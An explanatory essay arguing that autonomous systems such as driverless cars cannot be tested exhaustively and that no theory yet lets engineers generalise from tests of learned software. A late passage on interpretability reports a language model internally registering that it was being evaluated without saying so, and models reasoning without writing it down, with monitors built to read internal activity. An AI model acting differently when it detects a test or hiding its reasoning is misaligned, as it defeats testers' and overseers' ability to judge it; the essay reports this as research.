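# Why autonomous systems cannot be tested exhaustively, and why no theory fills the gap

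## The argument that testing alone must carry the evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but warehouse robots, drones and spacecraft that steer themselves also qualify. People who build or approve these systems need evidence that they will behave acceptably in use. Engineers can use physics to calculate much of how a bridge or a wing will behave in conditions nobody has tried, but they mostly have no comparable theory for a program that makes decisions, so they rely on tests. A familiar argument is that these tests can never be enough.

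Suppose a driverless car comes to an unfamiliar junction where five roads join at odd angles, a hedge hides one of them, and the traffic lights have failed. The developers never tested this layout, though the car has crossed forty thousand other junctions without trouble. Those crossings justify trusting the car here only if whatever made it succeed there is also at work at this junction, and somebody has to give a reason for thinking that it is.

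### Terms

Writers disagree about what counts as autonomous. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, require that a system make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, allows some human control and adds that the system works within bounded authority delegated by people. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, include anything that makes decisions from information about its surroundings, so a pressure-triggered landmine qualifies. This broad definition is useful because it shows that autonomy alone does not make a system hard to test.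 A simple landmine needs no new test methods because people understand what sets it off.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. A taxi company might confine its driverless cars to the mapped streets of one city, in dry weather, below 70 kilometres an hour. Such limits shorten the list of situations but do not make it complete, since the five-way junction with the dead traffic lights may still fall within them. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) write in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that autonomy in general has to work in a "wide and often poorly circumscribed range of circumstances".

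Exhaustive testing means trying every distinct situation, or every sequence of situations, that a system may meet. A memoryless controller that reads four on-off switches has sixteen possible inputs, and a tester can try them all in a minute. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised, so tests that exercise 150 of 200 listed junction layouts have 75 per cent coverage. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) measures coverage against all the situations that the software could conceivably encounter, but nobody can list them all. The paper gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no written requirement mentions this situation, testers who work from the requirements will not look for faults there. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, can reach 100 per cent even if no test includes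 an over-wide vehicle.

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile, hour or use. For example, American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per hundred million miles. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a requirement for safety-critical systems of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,400 years of continuous running.

A first-principles theory is a set of general laws from which people can calculate how a system will behave in untested conditions. Mechanics, for example, lets engineers calculate how far a steel beam will sag under a load it has never carried.

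### Test everything, or generalise

According to Porter and colleagues, to give assurance across the whole range of situations that a system may encounter, a tester can either try every scenario or try some and generalise to the rest.

Simple devices can be tested exhaustively, or nearly so. According to another paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, traditional testing works for anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parallel parking because a small number of variables describes everything those systems respond to. As designers add sensors and automate more of the steering, acceleration and braking, the number of variables grows until such testing is no longer feasible.

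Porter and colleagues write that "valid generalization is not possible without a model". They use "model" to mean an understanding of which factors change the outcome. It may be a set of equations or a rule of thumb, and it need not be wholly true so long as it predicts well. The less a tester understands about what causes a system's behaviour, the less far they can generalise from tested conditions to untested ones, and the more tests they need for the same confidence. The two options are therefore ends of a scale, with exhaustive testing needed only when the tester has no understanding of the system.

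Porter and colleagues illustrate a wrong model with a car that has learned to find the edge of the road. In many places the edge coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. If developers train and test the car only in those places, it may learn to respond to the rise and still find the edge in every test. When it comes to a cliff, it detects no rise and drives off. The car processed the world in the same way throughout, but the testers were wrong about what it was responding to, and more miles on kerbed roads would not have corrected them. This is why Porter and colleagues worry more about surprising behaviour than about bad behaviour. Operators can plan around a known weakness, but a success that nobody could have predicted damages confidence in the model as much as a failure does.

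### The premises

With that choice in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Generalising from tests to untested conditions requires a model of what drives the system's behaviour.
2. Physics supplies such a model for hardware, and nothing comparable exists for software and autonomy.
3. So the evidence for an autonomous system must come from tests.
4. The situations that the system may meet, and the behaviours it may show, are too many for tests to cover.
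5. Sampling those situations cannot establish very low failure rates before release.

The weaker version of the conclusion is that testing before release cannot, on its own, show that an autonomous system fails rarely enough. The stronger version, that nothing can show this before release, follows only if premise 3 is true and tests are the only source of evidence.

Premise 1 is the least controversial of the five, and its consequences are more serious for learned software. Engineers commonly test the worst case and assume that a system that copes with it will cope with anything milder. Sifakis reports that AI agents do not reliably behave this way, so a vehicle that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise warns that worst-case analysis may not work for autopilots. Passing a test at the five-way junction would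 therefore be weak evidence that a vehicle can handle an ordinary crossroads.

Premise 2 is false for software in general, but it looks sound if restricted to learned software. Sifakis points out that engineers have mathematical models of conventional software, which specify how each input and action changes the state of the program, and can use them to prove properties such as safety. He denies that adequate models exist for systems built by machine learning. A neural network is also a mathematical function, but researchers have so far verified only restricted properties, such as whether its output stays stable under small changes to the input, and these fall well short of safety for the whole vehicle. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, also attribute the gap to machine learning, which leaves no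 procedural logic to trace. Porter and colleagues add that models of decision-making do not carry over from one system to another the way aerodynamics does between aircraft.

The step to premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property, provides another kind of evidence, though Haugh and colleagues note tight limits on the size of system it can handle and the properties it can establish. Porter and colleagues, who supply the argument's starting point, do not take this step either. They want testers to obtain a model of how the system decides, check that model, and then generalise from it. They see the missing theory as a defect that designers and testers should repair, partly by building systems whose decisions people can inspect. Designers and testers may not be able to do this for a large neural network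 that drives a car, and where they cannot, premise 3 is roughly true in practice.

A recent case shows how far engineers can get without a theory of the decision-maker. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that decides where a small satellite should point, so that a sensor follows its target while keeping clear of the Sun. The team ran thousands of tests in a textbook-level simulation, another ten with the flight processor in the loop and eight with flight hardware, and the satellite's behaviour in orbit closely matched the results on the ground. But the comparison covers only one controller on one satellite, and the team ran the matching simulations after the flight, using starting conditions recorded in flight. More important, the network did no perception, and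 mechanics describes nearly everything it had to deal with. A good theory of the surroundings can apparently make up for part of the lack of a theory of the program, but nobody has equations of that quality for the drivers and pedestrians at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

### Coverage and sampling

Premise 4 ("too many situations") can hold without premise 5 ("too many miles"), and vice versa, though people often treat them as one complaint.

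If a car's owner will tolerate one failed crossing in a hundred, about 300 crossings drawn at random from real use, all of them successful, are enough to show at the customary 95 per cent confidence level that the car meets that standard. This holds even if the variety of junctions is endless, just as a pollster's margin of error barely depends on the size of the country. A relay, by contrast, may have only two positions but be required to stick no more than once in a hundred million hours. A tester can cover both positions in a second and learn almost nothing about the failure rate. A thousand relays running day and night would need more than eleven years to log a hundred million hours between them, and relays that just met the requirement would stick only once, on average, in that total.

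The two claims also attract different objections. The dispute about the number of driving situations is over whether testers can sort them into classes, so that one test stands for many; nobody doubts that the raw number is enormous. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* offers a method whose coverage rate testers can estimate accurately for the elementary adverse scenarios it considers. Sifakis holds that no meaningful coverage criteria yet exist for AI systems. Sorting situations into classes is a form of generalising, because it assumes that the system treats every member of a class alike. A car that steers by kerbs would not treat a cliff edge like the other members of the class its testers put it in. The coverage dispute therefore also concerns premise 1.

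In a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher objected that the usual calculation behind the sampling claim ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven without an accident. The researcher thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the claims the developer could already make. The premise is also limited to the period "before release", and a fleet in service accumulates miles that a test fleet cannot.

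*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, contains the calculation usually cited. It estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The estimates range from hundreds of millions of miles (the most quoted figure is 275 million without a fatality) to hundreds of billions, which the test fleets of the time would have taken tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive. This bears directly on premise 5 and on no other premise. The calculation treats a car as something that fails at some rate per mile, so the result would be the same whether the world had ten kinds of junction or ten billion. It therefore does not show that tests cannot cover every situation.

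Kalra and Paddock also conclude only that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries, which leaves room for other kinds of evidence. Later writers have sometimes overstated this finding. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits them with showing that demonstrating safety on public roads is statistically impossible, then offers simulation and formal verification as the solution. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* had already objected to this reading, and it is right about what Kalra and Paddock's report claims.

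The two halves of the argument usually appear separately. Sifakis sets out most of premises 1 to 4 for learned systems, but his case rests on missing models and coverage criteria and does not need a count of miles. The spacecraft paper by Hobbs and colleagues finds traditional verification insufficient for AI-enabled autonomy. It also describes a "trust gap", in which operators do not trust a system enough to give it the test opportunities that would earn their trust. But it neither makes the five-step argument nor cites Kalra and Paddock.

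The argument depends mostly on premise 2, as a comparison with bridges shows. Premises 4 and 5 are as true of bridges as of driverless cars, because a bridge meets more combinations of wind, traffic and temperature than anyone could test, and it must fail so rarely that no trial period could measure the rate. Engineers can still approve a bridge because mechanics lets them use the loads they have tested to predict how it will behave under loads they have not. The number of situations and the rarity of failure become obstacles only where such a theory is missing.

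## What physical theory lets engineers infer, and what software lacks

A calculation about brakes shows how much testing a physical theory can save. Suppose an obstacle stands 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at speed v. During a short delay t, while the car detects the obstacle and applies the brakes, it carries on at full speed and covers a distance vt. Friction then has to absorb the car's energy of motion, ½mv², with a force of μmg, where m is the car's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is a number for the grip between tyre and road. Dividing the energy by the force gives the braking distance, v²/(2μg), so the whole stopping distance is

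d = vt + v²/(2μg).

With a delay of half a second and μ = 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the car needs 39 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 58 metres from 25 m/s. At about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h, it needs all of the available 50 metres. If the half-second delay holds, engineers can infer that every lower speed is safe without testing each one.

Both terms of the formula grow with speed, so the stopping distance does too. Worst-case testing depends on this kind of relationship, called monotonic, because it lets one successful test cover a whole range of conditions. A car that stops in time from 22 m/s will also stop in time from any lower speed. Less grip lengthens the stopping distance, so with μ = 0.4, as on a wet road, the critical speed drops to about 18 m/s. An engineer who has checked the slipperiest road in the operational design domain has therefore covered all the grippier ones.

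The formula is also continuous, so a small enough change in speed or grip changes the stopping distance by as little as required. Near the critical speed, an extra 0.1 m/s adds about 0.4 metres. Continuity alone does not make interpolation safe, because a continuous curve can rise sharply and fall again between two test points. An engineer also needs a limit on how steep the curve can get, which the formula provides. Up to 23 m/s, each extra metre per second adds less than four metres.

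Finally, the formula includes every factor that matters, at least for this idealised car. Mass cancels out, and the colour of the paint and the shape of the obstacle never appear. Porter and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers are very confident that the factors they vary in a flight test are the ones that drive the aircraft's performance, so their remaining uncertainty comes mostly from imprecise measurement. Testers of a decision-making system also worry that they may have varied the wrong factors altogether. The usual statistical methods for designing tests don't account for this possibility.

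Flight testing uses the same reasoning. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it can safely fly. Aerodynamics lets engineers predict where the edges lie. Test pilots fly at points near those edges, and the engineers infer that the aircraft is safe inside them and would fail outside them. They don't have to test every combination inside the envelope or break an aircraft to find its limits.

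### Physical theory needs tests of its own

*A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points* (Harp, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes the work needed to check a model of an aircraft. Engineers first build the model and run it to get predictions. A test pilot then reproduces the exact conditions of one prediction in the air, and the engineers compare the result with the prediction. Each test point therefore checks the model under only one set of conditions.

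In one major US Air Force programme, the test plan for the aircraft's structure alone listed 2,199 test points. Pilots flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete them, about six attempts per point, and only 16 per cent of the flying produced usable data. Expanding the flight envelope took about six years. Harp and colleagues attribute five of those years to unusable data, assuming that every manoeuvre took about the same time. The waste came largely from requiring pilots to hit the model's conditions precisely, so it is not evidence that aerodynamics was wrong. The case shows that a mature theory can still need thousands of tests before anyone will rely on it for a particular aircraft.

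Simple versions of a theory can also fail to predict what engineers need to know. When a pilot moves the elevator, the aircraft's nose bobs up and down quickly. Harp and colleagues work through a textbook model with one wing and one tail, joined by a weightless rod. It predicts how fast the nose bobs, but not how soon the bobbing dies away. To find that, engineers use computers to solve the equations of airflow over the whole aircraft, and pilots still have to check the results in flight. Harp and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model to all the flight data, including the points that pilots missed, and they tried this on a T-38C training jet. The method assumes that similar flight conditions give similar results, which the physics of aircraft gives good reason to believe.

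Physical systems do not always change smoothly or monotonically. A bridge may sway more in a moderate wind that matches its natural frequency than in a gale, and a small increase in speed can make a smooth flow of air turbulent. But physics often lets engineers work out where such changes occur. For a fluid in a pipe, they can compute the Reynolds number from the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's width, and use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though they cannot easily calculate the turbulent flow itself. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and notes that every branch of physical science breaks down outside some range of conditions, and that students learn those limits along with the science. Users of a neural network have no comparable account of where its good behaviour stops.

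### Physics-based and decision-based execution

The course text *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* draws a general distinction from examples like the braking one, using "physics-based execution" for products such as conventional cars and aircraft. Their behaviour is continuous and, in many of the dimensions that matter, monotonic. Laws of nature also limit what can happen to them, so a pedestrian cannot appear from nowhere or move at 200 km/h. Safety regulation developed around such products. Engineers list the ways a part can fail, such as brakes not stopping the car or coming on when no one has applied them. They then assemble tests and an argument for each failure, and submit the result to a regulator or document it themselves.

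Under "decision-based execution", which covers software, no natural law constrains the response, and testers cannot assume that it is monotonic. They have to explore the whole operational design domain, however large it is. They most need to find faults that nobody has thought of, which a list of known faults cannot include, so they generate test inputs partly at random, hoping to expose them.

The distinction is useful but too sharp, because many programs behave continuously. If each number in a list changes by at most one, each entry in the sorted list also changes by at most one. Whether a program is continuous depends on which of its outputs the tester cares about. In route planning, when roadworks add a minute to one street, the quickest journey gets at most a minute longer, but the recommended route may switch to the other side of town.

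A driverless car also combines both kinds of execution, and the braking formula includes the software's decision-making in the delay t. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 16 metres of braking, so it can take up to 2.2 seconds to notice the obstacle and still stop in time. If its software takes three seconds, the car crashes, even though the earlier calculation showed 15 m/s to be safe. The delay may also depend on things that engineers could ignore when they considered only the mechanics, such as the colour of the obstacle or the angle of the sun. Mechanics does not rule out a program that detects the obstacle promptly at 20 m/s and too late at 12. The critical speed of 23 m/s is therefore a sound result about the brakes, but it applies to the whole car only if somebody can guarantee the value of t.

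### Jumps, design faults and novelty

A small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output because programs branch. Many instructions have the form "if this condition holds, do A; otherwise do B", and a tiny change in the input may flip the condition. For example, a car that brakes whenever its software puts the chance of an obstacle at 50 per cent or more will brake at 50.1 per cent but drive on at 49.9. The computer scientist David Parnas pressed this point in the 1980s, and *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) applied it to testing, concluding that success at two neighbouring test points does not establish success between them. Physical equipment has switches too, but usually few enough for engineers to check each setting separately and treat the behaviour within it as continuous. This is impractical for a program with thousands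 of branches.

Most neural networks chain together continuous operations, so their outputs are continuous in the mathematical sense. This weakens the case against testing if it rests on discontinuity alone. But the outputs can still change very steeply, and the car must eventually turn a number into a decision, such as whether to brake. Continuity in pixel values is also little help in judging which traffic situations are similar, because a child stepping out from behind a van alters only a few pixels in the camera image, while a passing cloud alters nearly all of them.

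Engineers have also long had a reliability theory for random physical failures, which happen when the parts of a machine wear, crack or corrode. They measure how often each component fails and use this to calculate how often the whole machine will. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, argues that none of this theory is relevant to software, because software is "pure design". It has no parts to wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes that were there from the start.

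If engineers add a spare pump, and each pump fails independently on one day in a thousand, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. A second copy of a program gives no such protection, because it fails on the same inputs as the first. Having separate teams write their own versions helps, but the experiments that Littlewood cites suggest that the versions still do not fail independently, perhaps because some inputs are hard for everyone. Working out how strongly their failures are linked appears to be as difficult as measuring the reliability of the whole system directly. Multiplying the modest failure rates of independent parts is one of the best ways to arrive at a very low failure rate on paper, but this method is mostly unavailable for software.

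Littlewood also thought that software designs tend to be unusually novel. Engineers in other fields reuse proven designs, so the record of older bridges gives them reason to trust a new one, whereas programmers often start again. Software also lets engineers attempt things that nobody would have tried with conventional hardware, such as flying an aircraft that is unstable without constant correction by a computer. In 1996, Littlewood suggested that computers in engine and flight controls were the biggest jump in design novelty in fifty years of civil aviation. Software reuse has become much more common since then. But a company that adapts an existing neural network gains less assurance from reuse than a bridge builder does, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in ways that nobody specified.

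Littlewood's account also needs some adjustment for learned software. He traces every failure to a human intellectual error, but in a trained network no programmer wrote the rule that went wrong. The cause may lie in the choice of training examples or in the training procedure. Littlewood is still right on his central point that ageing does not explain the failure and a theory of ageing will not predict it.

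Littlewood accepted that statistical models can often predict how reliable a program will be as its developers find and fix faults, provided the required reliability is not extreme. These models use the record of past failures and do not explain why the program behaves as it does. He also made an exception for programs so simple that people can argue convincingly that they contain no faults. A driverless car's perception software is far too complex for that exception to apply.

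### The "physics of decision making"

Porter and colleagues doubt that working out exactly how one driverless car makes its decisions would help much with the next one, because the "physics of decision making" can be "totally different between systems". They compare a simple landmine with a sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both perform much the same task, and people know that the mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. For the robot, people would have to find out how it recognises a target and judges distance, and the answers might not hold for a rival manufacturer's robot.

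People have a fairly good model of each other. Someone who sees a driver stop for pedestrians in daylight can reasonably expect the same driver to stop for a pedestrian in a clown costume. Porter and colleagues say it is risky for testers to extend this kind of common sense to machines.

Porter and colleagues describe a car that learned to find the road's edge by the rise in the ground, and so drives off a cliff. The car's behaviour is continuous in the height of the ground, but an observer who isn't watching that variable may report a sudden switch from good behaviour to bad. Porter and colleagues reject that description, and advise testers to correct their model of the car instead of marking the cliff on a map of bad spots. The example also shows that continuity is not enough when testers aren't watching the relevant variable.

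Some recent evidence weakens the strongest version of Porter and colleagues' claim that every system has its own physics, although testers cannot use it yet. Simon and colleagues report that large neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations even when they start from different random settings, and sometimes even when they differ in design, training data or objective. If researchers could make this finding precise, a theory of one network might apply to many, but they have not agreed on how to measure the similarity. Two networks that represent a junction in much the same way could also still make different decisions about when to cross it.

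Testers can obtain the decision model that Porter and colleagues ask for in different ways, depending on the system's design. If programmers wrote explicit rules, testers can read them, although a large set may be hard to follow. For a neural network, testers can vary the inputs systematically and record which features change the output. This takes a lot of realistic data, and recordings are of limited use for testing a machine that chooses where to look. For example, a drone that cannot identify an object may fly round it for a better view, and no recording made in advance can contain that decision.

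A compromise is to build the system from modules that pass readable results to one another. One module might find edges in an image, the next assemble the edges into shapes, and a third recognise an object. Testers can feed artificial inputs to each module and then to longer and longer chains of them. The inner workings of each module remain obscure, but testers can see its inputs and outputs. Developers often prefer a single large network because it is easier to optimise for performance, and each time they choose one, premise 2 becomes a little truer.

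### A program is already an exact mathematical object

Software lacks a comparable theory even though engineers have the exact instructions for a program and only approximate equations for a beam. A neural network is a long formula, and its owner can read every number in it. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can also record every weight (the adjustable numbers that training sets) at every step of training, and that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity.

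A neural network's formula determines its output for every possible input, with more certainty than mechanics can offer about any real beam. But the obvious way to use the formula is to put in one input and calculate the result, which amounts to running a test. The braking equation is valuable because its form shows that distance rises with speed, so engineers can draw a conclusion about infinitely many cases without calculating each one. For a network with billions of weights, nobody knows how to read off a comparable fact about its output for, say, all pedestrians at dusk.

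Physics has the same difficulty in places. The equations of fluid flow are known but very hard to solve for turbulent air, so engineers rely on shortcuts, such as the Reynolds number, that summarise many cases. Proofs sometimes provide such shortcuts for conventional programs. Good ones are scarce for learned software, and it is unclear whether any current research programme will supply them.

Even a perfect analysis of the network would establish only what the car will do given a camera image. Engineers would still need to know which images the world will produce and what other drivers will do next. A beam's surroundings are easier to account for, because a few numbers describe the load on it for most purposes.

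### Scaling laws and learning theory

The best-known quantitative regularities in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, are scaling laws. They describe how a network's test loss, its average error on examples kept out of training, falls as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of data or the computing power. Within one family of networks, the loss falls predictably, following a power law. If ten times the data cuts the loss by a fifth, another tenfold increase will cut it by about a fifth again. Companies use these curves to decide how to spend their computing budgets before they train a large model.

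Simon and colleagues compare these laws to early physical regularities such as Hooke's law for springs, which scientists also found by experiment and only later explained. No current framework can reliably predict how steep the curve will be from the data and the network's design, so developers have to train smaller models, measure the slope and extrapolate. The laws may still be useful, since engineers used Hooke's law long before anyone could derive it from the forces between atoms.

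The laws predict average behavior, which is not enough to establish that a car is safe. Suppose a car's detector misses one obstacle in a thousand. The average is the same whether the misses are random or the detector misses every cyclist carrying a ladder. Simon and colleagues compare the emerging theory of deep learning with statistical mechanics, which describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. An engineer designing a boiler can ignore individual molecules because the boiler bursts from their combined pressure. A car can kill someone through a single act, even if its average performance is excellent.

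Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, is much older. Its classical results guarantee that, for a simple enough model, the average error on new examples will very probably stay within a stated margin of the error on the training examples. But the new examples have to come from the same source as the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cliff if all the training roads had kerbs. Modern networks are also too complex for the classical guarantees to be of much use. Simon and colleagues note that these networks perform better than the classical theory can guarantee or explain.

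Newer work has produced some impressive predictions, one of which is simple to derive. Training lowers the loss in small steps whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. Near its minimum, the loss can be modelled as a bowl, ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. One training step takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. In real networks, when each step is computed from the full training set, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there without training breaking down. Researchers have worked out a good part of the reason, which is that the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions.

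This prediction is similar in kind to those of mechanics, and experiments match it closely, but it describes how training proceeds, not what the finished network will do at a junction. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive", favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and expect a theory that covers large language models to take considerable time. They also list a theory of natural data among the open problems. For driving, that would mean a mathematical description of what roads and road users look like. They are nonetheless confident that a theory will come. They argue that decades of failed effort should not count heavily against this, because today's networks are recent, far more people now study them, and major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are fair reasons to expect progress, but regulators cannot use them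 to approve a car.

### Estimating failures from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, are working on something closer to what testers need. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing its weights, without first observing a failure in a sample. The researchers do not allow themselves to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole network or for any component of it. A low error on a hundred random inputs, for example, does not entitle them to assume a low error on average. Testers without a theory have to make this assumption, so a method that avoided it would considerably weaken premise 2.

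The results so far are narrower than the goal. The group has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of layered neural network. Given the weights, it estimates the network's average output over random bell-curve inputs to a chosen accuracy, with less computation than running the network on many such inputs and averaging the results. The accuracy holds on average over networks with random weights. This does not cover trained networks, because training puts structure into the weights, and that structure makes the network useful and possibly dangerous.

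Winer says the group still needs estimators for other kinds of network, tools that detect structure as training adds it, a way to handle real-world inputs rather than ones drawn from bell curves, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. For a car, defining "collision" would probably be only a start. The work proves that calculation can beat sampling in some cases, but it does not yet apply to any network used for driving.

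### What interpretability has delivered

Interpretability researchers look for a decision model directly, by studying what happens inside a trained network. They originally aimed to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how these produce its behaviour. Such an explanation would be almost exactly the model that Porter and colleagues ask testers to obtain. Most of the leading work concerns language models rather than cars, but its progress gives a fair idea of how hard the task is.

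In late 2025 the interpretability page of the AI company Anthropic, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, still said of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct practical use. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that researchers can measure progress towards it even without a precise definition of full understanding. For example, they can replace part of a network's internal activity with the activity that an explanation predicts, and see whether the network still performs as well. The essay adds that current methods score far below the maximum on such measures.

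Practical tools have improved in the meantime. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked important findings by other methods. When they used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, they found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, though its output never mentioned it.

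That finding matters for testing in general because, if a system can detect that it is in a test, the test itself may be one of the factors that drive its behaviour, and testers find that factor very hard to vary. The finding does not establish that the model behaved differently because it detected the test. A beam carries its load the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, and the causal factors that mechanics lists for brakes never had to include whether the brakes detect a test.

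A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this translation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

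The two teams may have changed course because they needed results soon, and not because the old goal was impossible. Lindsey gives urgency as a main reason. Anthropic's models have been involved in real incidents that somebody has to investigate, and the written reasoning that people used to read for clues is becoming less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Either way, two of the best-placed groups in the world have stopped making a full decision model their main objective, so testers should not plan on receiving one in the next few years. Written reasoning, one of the easier sources of a partial model, is also becoming less useful to them.

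### How strong the premise is

Some theory exists even for learned software. Scaling laws predict average error, and the mathematics of training has begun to make predictions that experiments confirm. A defensible version of premise 2 is that no existing theory predicts a learned system's decisions in particular untested situations precisely enough to replace testing them. Everything from Parnas's branches to Lindsey's change of priorities is consistent with that version, and the random-weight results that Winer describes do not yet cast doubt on it.

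The precision a system needs depends on how much harm it can do to people. A warehouse robot that moves at walking pace among padded shelves may need only good average performance and a reliable emergency stop. For a car at 23 m/s, engineers have a theory that predicts what happens after the brakes come on, but they have to rely mainly on tests for the half-second before that.

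## How many situations and behaviours there are to test

Suppose the testers of a driverless car describe a junction by twenty factors, such as the layout, the light, the rain and the speed of the nearest cyclist. Each factor has five levels, so rain might be absent, light, steady, heavy or torrential. Two factors give 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, three give 125, and all twenty give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one second per test, running them all would take about three million years.

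That figure depends heavily on how many levels the testers chose for each factor. For the same junction, two levels per factor give about a million combinations, which the same test bench finishes in twelve days, while ten levels would take it three trillion years. Five levels of rain are enough only if the car responds the same way to all the rain within each level. The total also includes combinations that never occur, such as packed snow on a road at 35°C.

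The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that a military system may encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. It gives no calculation, but thirteen to eighteen factors with five levels each would produce about that range. The estimate looks low, because the guidebook lists ten factors for weather and eight for terrain, before counting traffic, bystanders, teammates or an enemy.

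According to the guidebook, a system can interact with the world in an "unmanageably large" number of ways, so the whole system cannot be tested comprehensively. The guidebook recommends combining many kinds of evidence, including results from simulators that are expected to run trillions of scenarios. A trillion combinations would therefore not in itself make testing hopeless, at least in simulation.

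Counting camera images gives a far larger number. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, and each number can take 256 values. There are therefore 256 to the power of 196,608 possible images, a number with more than 473,000 digits. But nearly all of these images look like coloured static, which a working camera on a car never records. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other.

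Even without the noise, the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard a system is to test. A garden lamp could use the same camera and switch on when the average brightness falls below a set value. It would have the same number of possible inputs as the car, but a tester could check it in minutes.

### Time and choice

The traffic at a junction also changes while the car is crossing it. Suppose another driver can brake, accelerate, hold speed, or move left or right, and chooses again at each of ten moments. From a single starting position, that driver can produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different histories. A second driver with the same options raises the total to 5²⁰. Many of these histories are implausible, such as swerving left and right ten times, but the order of events can matter a great deal. A driver who brakes and then cuts across the car's lane poses a different problem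 from one who cuts across and then brakes.

The car's own choices affect what happens next. If it edges forward to see past a hedge, a cyclist on the other side may notice it and stop, but if it waits, the cyclist may ride through. If the car has three options at each of the ten moments, the tree of everything it and one other driver could do has 15¹⁰ branches, about 577 billion. A fixed program that always makes the same choice in the same position will follow only 9.8 million of them. But testers generally have to run the program to find out which ones, and a small change to it can send the car down branches that nobody has tried.

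*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) includes the contents of the system's memory in the count of situations to test. A car can respond differently to two scenes that look identical to a tester if, in only one of them, it remembers a pedestrian who has since stepped behind a van.

A car's responses may also vary between runs of the same scenario, for example because of sensor noise or small differences in calculation time, so one successful run per scenario is not enough. To rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails on one run in twenty, testers need 59 runs of that scenario without a failure.

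Some systems keep learning while in use. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), based on a review of 45 papers and consultation with practitioners, points out that the same input can then lead to different results at different times. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might be a poor lesson on other brown ground. Test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. Haugh and colleagues conclude that testers would have to predict how the system may change as well as measure its current state.

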